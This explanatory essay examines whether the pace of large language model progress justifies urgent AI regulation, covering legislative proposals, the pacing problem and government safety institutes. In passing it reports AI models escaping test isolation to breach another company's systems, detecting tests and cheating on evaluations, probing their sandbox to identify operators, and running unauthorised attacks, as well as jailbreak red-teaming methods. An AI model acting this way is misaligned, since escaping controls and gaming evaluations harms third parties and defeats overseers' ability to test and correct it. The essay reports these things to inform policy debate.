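# How the pace of large language model progress shapes arguments for urgent AI regulation

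## What the argument from fast AI progress claims

A large language model is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text, and now often from images, code and practice tasks. It can answer questions, write software and act as an agent, carrying out a job on a computer over many steps with little supervision. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022, made such systems famous. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Few organisations can afford to build one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

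A model's abilities come from training rather than from instructions written line by line. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections in a large network whenever the output is wrong, and the developers then test the model to find out what it can do. According to Bengio and colleagues, new abilities sometimes appear without warning, and tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform in real use. Legislatures that regulate frontier models must therefore write rules while developers are still discovering what the models can do.

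The argument from pace holds that fast AI progress is itself a reason for governments to act urgently. People seldom spell it out in full, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. The capabilities of frontier models are rising fast.
2. Serious risks rise with those capabilities.
3. Governments take longer to respond than the risks take to arrive.
4. Acting late costs more than acting early.

The conclusion is that governments should act now. Dario Amodei argues for this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds frontier models and so has a commercial stake in how governments regulate them. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He argues that AI could go from a toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the several years that the US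 Congress can take to act. He grants that governments often have good reason to be slow, since their powers are grave.

### Where the disputes fall

Critics dispute every step of the argument. Whether capabilities are rising fast depends partly on how they are measured, because a model can score well on a test and still perform poorly at work. Critics who question the link between capability and risk think the time available to regulate depends on adoption. They argue that a powerful model changes little until people and organisations use it, and that this spread, known as diffusion, can take years. If they are right, governments also have more time than the argument assumes. How quickly governments have passed rules in the past, and how long those rules stayed useful, also helps show whether the state is too slow.

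Advocates of waiting mainly dispute the claim that regulating too late is worse than regulating too early. A bad rule can be hard to remove, and keeping a decision open until more is known has a benefit that economists call option value.

The argument depends largely on how soon a serious risk will arrive compared with how long a law takes to come into force. Suppose a law takes four years from first draft to enforcement, and the risk is two years away. Legislators who start today will be two years late, and those who wait for the harm will be four years late. That is a decent case for starting today, but it is also a problem for anyone proposing only a law, which would be late either way. If the risk were ten years away, legislators could study it for six years and still finish on time, however fast the models improved in the meantime. Fast progress alone therefore doesn't establish urgency,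 which depends on the gap between when the risk arrives and when a law could take effect.

### The pacing problem

The gap between the pace of technology and the pace of law is called the pacing problem, and worry about it is older than language models. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that technology was accelerating while the law was, if anything, slowing down. He pointed to gridlocked legislatures, increasingly rigid agencies and slow courts. He expected that obsolete rules would continue to govern some problems and that others would get no meaningful oversight.

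American food law provides an example of an obsolete rule. In 1958, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare, Congress prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Researchers later found that a large share of chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that almost all food contains traces of possible carcinogens. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts stopped them, and Congress did not update the provision until 1996.

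In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Professor Marchant gave the example of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Marchant recalled discussions fifteen years earlier in which some participants insisted that only binding law would be adequate, yet in 2021 the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology. The example shows that lawmaking was slow but not that the slowness hurt anyone, which the argument from pace also requires.

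Marchant's 2021 essay recommends soft law, although other people cite the pacing problem in support of urgent legislation. Soft law consists of guidelines, standards and codes of conduct that no court enforces directly. Marchant recommends it because waiting for legislatures would, in his view, be irresponsible. However, he and a colleague, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, had collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI, and about two-thirds of them had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance.

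In *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Tekla Emborg pointed out that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law did not anticipate systems like ChatGPT, and argued that European regulators should have more power to adapt.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a related difficulty in 1980. Society can still control a technology early in its life but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent," he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, factories, jobs, habits and political interests have grown up around the technology, and they resist change.

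Leaded petrol shows how costly and slow controlling a technology can become. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts warned of the health effects at a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925. Leaded petrol spread across the world anyway. Countries began to phase it out only in the 1970s, and a 1998 European agreement set off the phase-out in Europe. This history fits the second half of the dilemma much better than the first, because the warning came near the start and ignorance was not the main obstacle.

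Both sides of the AI debate can cite Collingridge. Those who want rules now will stress that a technology is easiest to control before it becomes entrenched, while those who want to wait will stress that early regulators don't know what they should be controlling. Collingridge's answer, as Genus and Stirling describe it, was to keep options open, choose courses that people can later correct, and manage entrenchment. A rigid statute may conflict with this advice, and so may doing nothing, because the technology becomes entrenched while the government deliberates.

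Some AI policy has followed this pattern. Amodei writes that safety advocates, including Anthropic, focused for years on measures that would preserve options or show early what was coming: transparency laws, chip export controls, and data on how AI affects jobs. He now considers these measures insufficient, though he concedes that good policy was hard to design before AI's larger effects had appeared.

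The dilemma is less disabling in practice than it sounds, if environmental and safety regulation since the 1970s is a fair guide. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews that record and finds a good deal of success, even with nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest example of his dilemma. The United States has had one large-scale failure of a commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the projected number of deaths from its radiation is zero. Regulators also made car manufacturers reduce pollution, though only after millions of dirty cars were on the road.

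*Social Control of Technological Risks* counts catching up late as a success only where the damage is not sudden or irreversible, and for AI that condition matters more than the good news. The article also lists the kinds of technology whose risks have been hardest to manage, including "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which is a fair description of a large language model. The record with cars and reactors is therefore only modest reassurance, and much of the disagreement over whether regulating late does more harm than regulating hastily depends on how reversible people expect the harms of AI to be.

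### The evidence dilemma

The AI version of this problem, the evidence dilemma, comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its first full edition (Bengio, 2025) warned that policymakers would often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without a large body of scientific evidence. Measures taken before the evidence is firm may prove useless or harmful, but if policymakers wait, protection may come too late. Collingridge worried that control would become expensive, whereas the evidence dilemma includes the possibility that it could become impossible, for instance after a sudden leap in capabilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's government commissioned, quotes the passage on this possibility in setting out its own approach.

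Something close to this happened in 2025, when several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards, Bengio and colleagues report. They had no proof that the models were dangerous, but they treated the lack of proof of safety as reason enough to act. The tests did not settle whether the safeguards were necessary, because nobody can say with confidence how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would stop an attacker who had good instructions.

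More time does not automatically bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Both editions of the review aim to supply evidence to the people who must choose a policy, but neither recommends one.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think governments have an option that is usually overlooked, which is to regulate in order to get evidence. They propose fifteen regulatory goals for doing so. They also distrust demands for a very high standard of proof, which industries used to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. That history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a call for more evidence, but it can't show that the call is wrong for AI, where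 some of the feared harms have not happened yet.

### Four different remedies

"Act now" leaves open what governments should do, and advocates often run together four proposals that work in different ways.

The most familiar is a law, in which a legislature places binding duties on AI developers and sets penalties for violations. A law can compel unwilling companies to comply, but it is also the slowest of the four to produce and amend. Anyone who believes strongly in the pacing problem therefore has some reason not to rely on legislation.

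A safety institute is a government body that tests frontier models and studies their risks, usually without power to make rules. Britain's AI Security Institute is one, and it also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. People who want to wait before legislating can support such an institute without contradicting themselves, since it produces the evidence they are waiting for, but it cannot by itself restrict what anyone does.

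An agile regulator does have binding powers, and can change its rules quickly without a new law. Emborg gives the example of letting the European Commission add whole areas of use to the EU AI law's high-risk list, or remove them, subject to objection by the European Parliament or by the member states' governments in the Council. Emborg acknowledges that this approach sacrifices some democratic legitimacy, and also acknowledges the objection that shifting rules may put off investors. In the invented example above, such a regulator would shorten the four years.

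A limit on development would lengthen both. The best-known proposal is Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other research and the use of systems already on the market could continue, although both critics and supporters have sometimes taken the letter for a call to halt AI altogether. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed by the time Kahn (2023) reported on the letter for Fortune.

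A single plan can combine these remedies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, government requirements for such access, and coordinated limits on the rate of progress. A reader could accept the evaluators but reject the limits, or think the limits would be pointless without the evaluators. Evidence that governments are slow supports some of these proposals more than others.

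Amodei recalls thinking in 2023 that a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026 he was calling for slower progress, citing AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had requested. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the call was gaining traction. These leaders' support is weak evidence for the argument's premises. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, while *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) counted at least one wave of safety alarm a year since the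 pause letter. Also in September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

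## The case for binding rules now

People who want legislation first, despite its slowness, usually argue that AI companies will not restrain themselves unless a law compels them. By late 2026 AI companies had spent more than two years promising to manage the risks of their own models, and many of these advocates think that voluntary approach failed.

In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Karen Kornbluh (2026), a former American ambassador who writes the newsletter AI Accountability Project, makes this case from outside the industry. She traces the promises from a 2024 summit in Seoul to a "morally binding" White House accord in September 2026. She contrasts them with a test by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its investigators posed as would-be attackers and got usable plans for bombing a target and sabotaging the power grid from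 four leading chatbots, in less than 12 hours each time. Kornbluh points out that carmakers, banks and drugmakers must follow safety rules, while the federal centre that tests AI models runs a voluntary scheme on about $10 million a year.

The investigators' result is good evidence that the companies' safeguards fail. It is weaker evidence of danger, because it doesn't show how much the plans would add to what an attacker could find elsewhere.

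In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for mandatory standards. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition insisted that the government set those standards itself. Under a pure transparency law, a company discloses its safety plan but still chooses what goes into it. The coalition wanted to take that choice away and make independent audits compulsory.

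A cross-party committee of the British House of Commons has also concluded that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to access models, control how companies use them internally and stop a dangerous one. It also argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, so on this view safety rules would help adoption.

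### Two closing windows

Advocates of urgent law often warn that a window is closing. One version of this warning is Collingridge's worry that a technology becomes harder to control as it spreads. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes this line. It contrasts rules that take years with a technology that changes in months, and notes that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass. Yet it also warns that the Act may be premature and could lock institutions into a course that doesn't fit how AI develops. It recommends more expertise, better foresight and faster policymaking. A reader can therefore accept that the window is closing and still reject a hurried statute.

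Amodei argues that there is also a political window for regulation, because visible risks and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually open to action. Nobody knows how long that will last, which is a decent reason to introduce bills soon. But a weak law could use up the political will for a stronger one, so it also matters which bill passes first.

### How Amodei came to support binding law

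Amodei at first argued against binding rules. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form those risks would take or how to test for them. He concluded that a law written then would probably create pointless paperwork and miss the most important dangers.

He had some evidence for this from his own company, Anthropic, which has a voluntary rulebook called the Responsible Scaling Policy. He says its history shows that when developers fix a list of safety requirements in advance, requirements that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. Such problems are harder to correct in a statute than in a company's own policy. For these reasons he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024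 California bill on catastrophic risks.

Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. The plan was to learn from the disclosures and write precise rules once the dangers were clearer.

By June 2026 Amodei thought that moment had come. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says proved frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He was more tentative about other dangers, saying that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting autonomously might not be far behind. By his own account, then, only cybersecurity risks had already met his condition for legislating.

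An incident at OpenAI soon provided evidence about model autonomy. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

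Amodei bases his proposal for the new rules on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Cars, aircraft and drugs are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed badly. He wants frontier models to be tested before release, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any model that fails the technical tests.

The comparison with aviation has two weak points. Aircraft engineers have mature tests, but tests of language models are harder to trust because some models can detect when they are being tested. Aviation rules also concentrate on what happens once an aircraft enters service. An aircraft that fails on the test stand rarely hurts anyone beyond the airfield, but OpenAI's models reached another company's systems while still under test, and a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented that.

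Amodei does not expect the aviation model to last for ever. He writes that the strongest systems may come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material, which would require harsher measures, but he does not want to legislate for that yet.

His company, Anthropic, has an obvious interest in these rules. Testing requirements cost less, relative to revenue, for a large developer that already tests its models than for a small rival, but a power to block releases would apply to Anthropic's own products. Other companies with similar interests now ask for binding rules too. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and OpenAI wants governments to set agreed safeguards now and strengthen them later. The details of these proposals matter more than the fact that companies are asking to be regulated.

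### Stricter for models, lighter for drugs

In the same essay, Amodei fears that regulators will miss serious risks from AI itself, but he is more afraid that they will hold up progress on the things AI helps to invent, such as drugs. A drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, and he expects AI to produce more candidates than the system can handle. He wants regulators to work out now what it would take to accept AI predictions of toxicity and dosing in place of slower experiments, and to consider quicker routes to approval.

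These positions are compatible, but pace alone can't explain both. Fast progress is a reason to suspect that existing rules no longer fit, but it doesn't show whether they are too strict or too loose. Drug regulators already apply heavy scrutiny, on the assumption that most candidates will fail, while American developers of frontier models face little compulsory scrutiny. A bad drug also mainly hurts the people who take it, and trials expose small groups before the public, whereas a model that helps someone build a biological weapon could kill people who have never used it.

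Amodei's case for lighter drug approval relies on a forecast that AI will make drugs safer and more effective. This is in tension with his 2023 view that forecasts were too uncertain a basis for binding AI rules, though he partly answers the problem by proposing that regulators rely on the new methods only once they work. An agency that tests AI models could also face the overload he predicts for drug regulators. Developers release new models several times a year, so a testing process that took years would amount to a ban, and an FAA for AI would have to work much faster than the drug regulators he wants to reform.

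### What the main proposals would require

Anthropic's June 2026 plan, as Amodei summarises it, would apply to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A qualified outside body would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or deter deployment only over these four dangers, with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

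The plan looked narrower as a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. A launch could be blocked over a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so automated research was no longer a ground for blocking a launch. The danger would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), and the bill would override some state laws. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

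An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals the company had advocated since June. Safety advocates were angry. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it read as though business interests had won out, and that it arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than before. That can happen if officials who now improvise with broad powers must in future prove that a catastrophe is imminent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic then said it would revise the bill.

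The SAFE AI Act goes much further. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge it the strongest of three serious bills in Congress. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government's testing centre could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Violations would carry civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

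Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that bill as pending before a House committee. It would override state safeguards, a provision that ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* opposed. Trahan's revised text leaves stronger state laws alone, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revised text relies on independent verification organisations and, unlike the SAFE AI Act, sets no binding federal safety standards. The third bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before each release.

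California may move sooner than Congress. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that a state agency had developed with four outside experts. They are separate from the 2025 California report and much tougher. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state should set baseline standards, rather than the companies. Independent verifiers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build its own successors. The recommendations are addressed to legislators and are not yet law.

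| Proposal | Who tests the models | Who sets the safety standards | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's plan | Government agency or authorised private bodies | Left open in Amodei's summary | Block deployment over named dangers | Draft bill under revision |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal government | Block release; emergency halt | Discussion draft |
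| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards | Block dangerous models | Revised text without its original Republican co-lead |
| California recommendations | Independent verifiers | State government | Emergency shutdown | Awaiting legislation |

### Whether the case needs a forecast

Some of the case for legislation doesn't depend on models continuing to improve. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a government that was apparently caught by surprise and scrambled to respond to a frontier AI company, using powers not designed for such systems and giving the company no due process. The institute wants legislation as soon as possible to fix this. On that argument, a statute would protect companies from arbitrary government action as well as the public from companies.

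Rules on incident reporting and containment don't depend much on forecasts either, because the incidents have already happened. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that models have gained unauthorised access to outside databases and that risks once thought hypothetical are now documented.

However, pace contributes little to this version of the argument. If a company sells a dangerous product that no law covers, legislators should act whether the product improves every month or never changes. Rapid progress adds a reason not to wait for several more incidents. The more ambitious powers, such as caps on AI building AI, depend on a forecast, and people who doubt it can reasonably support the rest of a bill.

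Legislators can't avoid prediction altogether, though. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in spring 2027, most of it would take effect in autumn 2028 and apply to models that nobody has built yet. Legislators who write a law for the models of 2026 are assuming that those of 2028 will pose similar risks. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in Science by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, proposed requirements that tighten automatically when models reach certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Legislators would then not have to agree on a forecast, but the law would depend heavily on tests that models may learn to recognise.

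### Whether hurried law would aim badly

Amodei's experience with his own company's rulebook is some of the best evidence against legislating quickly. He responds by proposing to confine the law to a few named dangers. Others would also keep technical detail out of the statute. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the July FRONTIER Act for licensing outside organisations to judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, instead of writing detailed standards into law. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill spares start-ups by covering only developers that spend heavily on AI research.

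The July bill showed the limits of this reply. Within about a month, after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Loss of control was already a known worry, but legislators can name the right danger and still miss the stage at which it appears, which in this case was during testing inside the company. The November proposals from California and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors both cover models before public release.

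Those who would rather wait can fairly say that the delay improved the legislation, an example of option value. But the improvement came after models broke into another company's systems, and relying on such incidents is an uncomfortable way to learn. Legislators might have learned the same thing with less harm from an early law that required incident reporting, provided they were willing to amend it.

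A short list of dangers also leaves some out, such as the bombing plan in Kornbluh's example, which falls outside all four of Anthropic's categories. Adding conventional attacks would close that gap, but each addition broadens the law and brings back the problem the list was meant to solve. A short list seems better for a power as drastic as blocking a model, while lighter duties such as reporting incidents can safely cover more dangers.

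### Whether it is already too late

Some people warn of dangers that could arrive before an ordinary statute takes effect. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who sees "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. Hashim and colleagues support the bill but say time is its biggest problem. Someone who shares Christiano's worry could go further and conclude that Congress has missed its chance.

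That conclusion is too strong, because the same bill would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, and those could be used almost as soon as the bill passed. No one knows when the danger will arrive, either. If a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe before a law could take effect, the law could still help in the other 90% of cases. The possibility of being too late is a reason to bring forward the parts that can start quickly and to use faster remedies alongside them. Only someone nearly certain that the deadline is very short would have reason to give up on legislation.

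Whether Congress can move quickly is a separate problem. *Congress moves at tech pace* celebrated the FRONTIER Act's introduction just seven weeks after a discussion draft, which is fast by congressional standards. But passing a bill is harder than introducing one, and by December the act's two main sponsors no longer formally backed the same text. The White House has acted faster, without a new statute. Its AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In California, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

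## The case for government AI safety institutes

Most of the bills above would let a government stop a dangerous model, which assumes that someone in government can recognise one. Supporters of safety institutes want to build that ability first, or at least alongside a law. They argue that if models change every few months, a government needs its own experts testing them all the time.

A developer has a new model to itself before release, so it learns of new abilities before any official does. Sometimes those abilities surprise the developer too. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). All three had a commercial interest in impressing him and may have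 exaggerated. Even so, a government that hears about a model only from its maker has to trust the maker to choose which tests to run and which results to share.

Regulators also need to be able to measure what a model can do. If a statute lets officials block any model that gives novices serious help with a biological weapon, someone has to decide whether a particular model does that, and the decision has to survive a challenge from a company with billions of dollars at stake. Some legislators are already counting on the government to have this expertise. Kornbluh describes a plan from Senator Mark Kelly that would give federal agencies and national laboratories six months to publish hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each level. Agencies that had never tested a frontier model would struggle to meet that deadline.

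Governments can also use testing to estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of closed models, which stay under their developers' control, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So when officials find a worrying hacking ability in a new closed model, they may have only a few months before people can download a similar model that no company can withdraw. Legislators could plan around that gap, though it covers only hacking and not other dangers.

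Institutes are also quick to set up, because ministers can create one without passing a law. Britain's began as a taskforce in 2023, and Sunak announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit. By early February 2024 it had taken on 23 new researchers in about four months and had begun testing models before release. The EU's AI Act took far longer to pass, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Act binds companies, while the British institute can't order anyone to do anything.

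### From access agreement to published finding

The work begins with an agreement between the institute and a developer. These agreements are voluntary in both the US and the UK, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to sign. Testers therefore depend on the developer's consent both for access and for the time they get before a launch.

Staff then attack the model to find its weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. The New York Times watched four experts at the British institute try to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions until it complied. Other tests measure what a model can do without safeguards. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from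 Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster.

The institute shares its findings with the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, says companies try to fix the problem and then report back. His team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's then-newest chatbot.

Institutes publish their findings last, and only in part. The British institute released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, but it shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. That is sensible for anything that would help an attacker, but it means outsiders can judge only part of the institute's work.

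Government institutes have published test results on leading models since May 2024, when the British institute reported its first. Late that year, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. In 2026 the British institute reported on Mythos Preview and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

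The tests' effect on what companies release is harder to judge. OpenAI says outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but the effects that testers describe in public are mostly repairs to safeguards, and neither institute can cancel a launch. Some of the repairs seem to have helped. Computer Weekly reported that the British testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safety rules, and that several model generations later they needed several hours, though they could still get past the protections of every system they tried. The institute's reports of flaws probably contributed to the improvement, but companies also had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards.

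The British institute also coordinates the *International AI Safety Report*, which had an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in 2025 and 2026. By the institute's figures, an open model can match a frontier model's hacking ability in less than the time between two editions. A yearly review is a good way to set out what scientists agree on, but officials need test results to assess a model announced last week.

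### What the two institutes have to spend

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. It pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000, and many of its staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. The American centre is much poorer and will receive about $10 million in 2026. By April 2024, when it agreed to test models jointly with the British institute, it was working under its original name, the AI Safety Institute.

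Kornbluh compares that $10 million with the $2.1 billion that she says the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends each year on overseeing drugs, 210 times as much. The New York Times gives the same figure for the AI centre. The comparison makes the centre look more neglected than it is, because the two bodies do different jobs. The FDA decides whether each new drug may go on sale and then monitors the drugs already on the market, while the centre tests a small number of models and does not decide whether they may be released.

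Britain's institute is a fairer comparison because it does similar work. Its annual budget is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used, nearly nine times the American centre's, even though the leading developers it tests are mostly American. The American centre's $10 million would pay about fifty people at the British institute's top pay rate below senior leadership, with nothing left for computing.

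Computing is a growing part of the cost of testing, so a small budget could mean fewer tests. It can also make a dangerous model look harmless, because an AI agent often does better on a task when testers give it more computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the British institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

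### Whether governments will leave them alone

A minister can redirect an institute as quickly as another minister set it up. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, re-established the American institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a statement welcoming the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. In 2026 the president ordered the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported, and that year the body was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

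The new duties matter more than the new names. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes the centre responsible for representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an odd job for a body whose findings other countries are supposed to trust.

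The centre's published work has shifted too. Since the first renaming, the individual models in NIST's list of assessments have been Chinese. They include several DeepSeek models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which the centre tested jointly with Britain. The centre may well be testing American models without publishing the results, since Kornbluh describes its current testing regime as secret. Either way, Americans can more easily read their government's assessments of Chinese models than of the models most of them use.

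Supporters can fairly reply that the testing continued through two renamings and a change of president. Congress could protect it further by writing the centre's duties and budget into law, though that would give up some of the speed that made an institute attractive.

### What they can do without powers

A more basic weakness is that access to models is voluntary. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, yet Britain's was the only government body outside the United States that received Mythos Preview for safety testing. A company whose model might embarrass it could give testers only a few days with it, or no access. The leading developers have mostly cooperated so far, and a refusal would attract attention, but that pressure does little to sway a company that doesn't want good relations with governments. This is presumably why the House of Commons committee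 counted the lack of powers to access models among the gaps in British law.

Even with full access, an institute can only advise. In September 2026 the British institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Such attacks tamper with software or services that other people rely on. The institute could warn OpenAI and the public, but it could not require anyone to fix the model or hold it back.

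Having no regulatory powers can help a safety institute. Engineers may speak more openly to a visiting researcher than to an inspector who can fine their employer, and a company has less reason to send its lawyers to every meeting. A government could keep this benefit by having one body test models and another make the rules. Someone still has to act on the findings, though, and at present that is usually the company.

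Two early fears about the British AI safety institute have not held up well. Eastern Eye recalls that in 2023 many critics thought it might slow innovation or duplicate work that companies were already doing. The institute can't block a release, so it has little means of slowing anyone down. It also found major safety gaps in every leading model it examined, which shows that the companies' own testing was not enough.

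### Whether the tests can keep up

Models are getting better at defeating tests. In July 2026 the British institute found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In April it had described placing an AI agent in a sealed environment on its research platform and trying to hide the agent's location from it. The agent identified the institute and one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do that may also be able to tell when it is being tested and should behave well.

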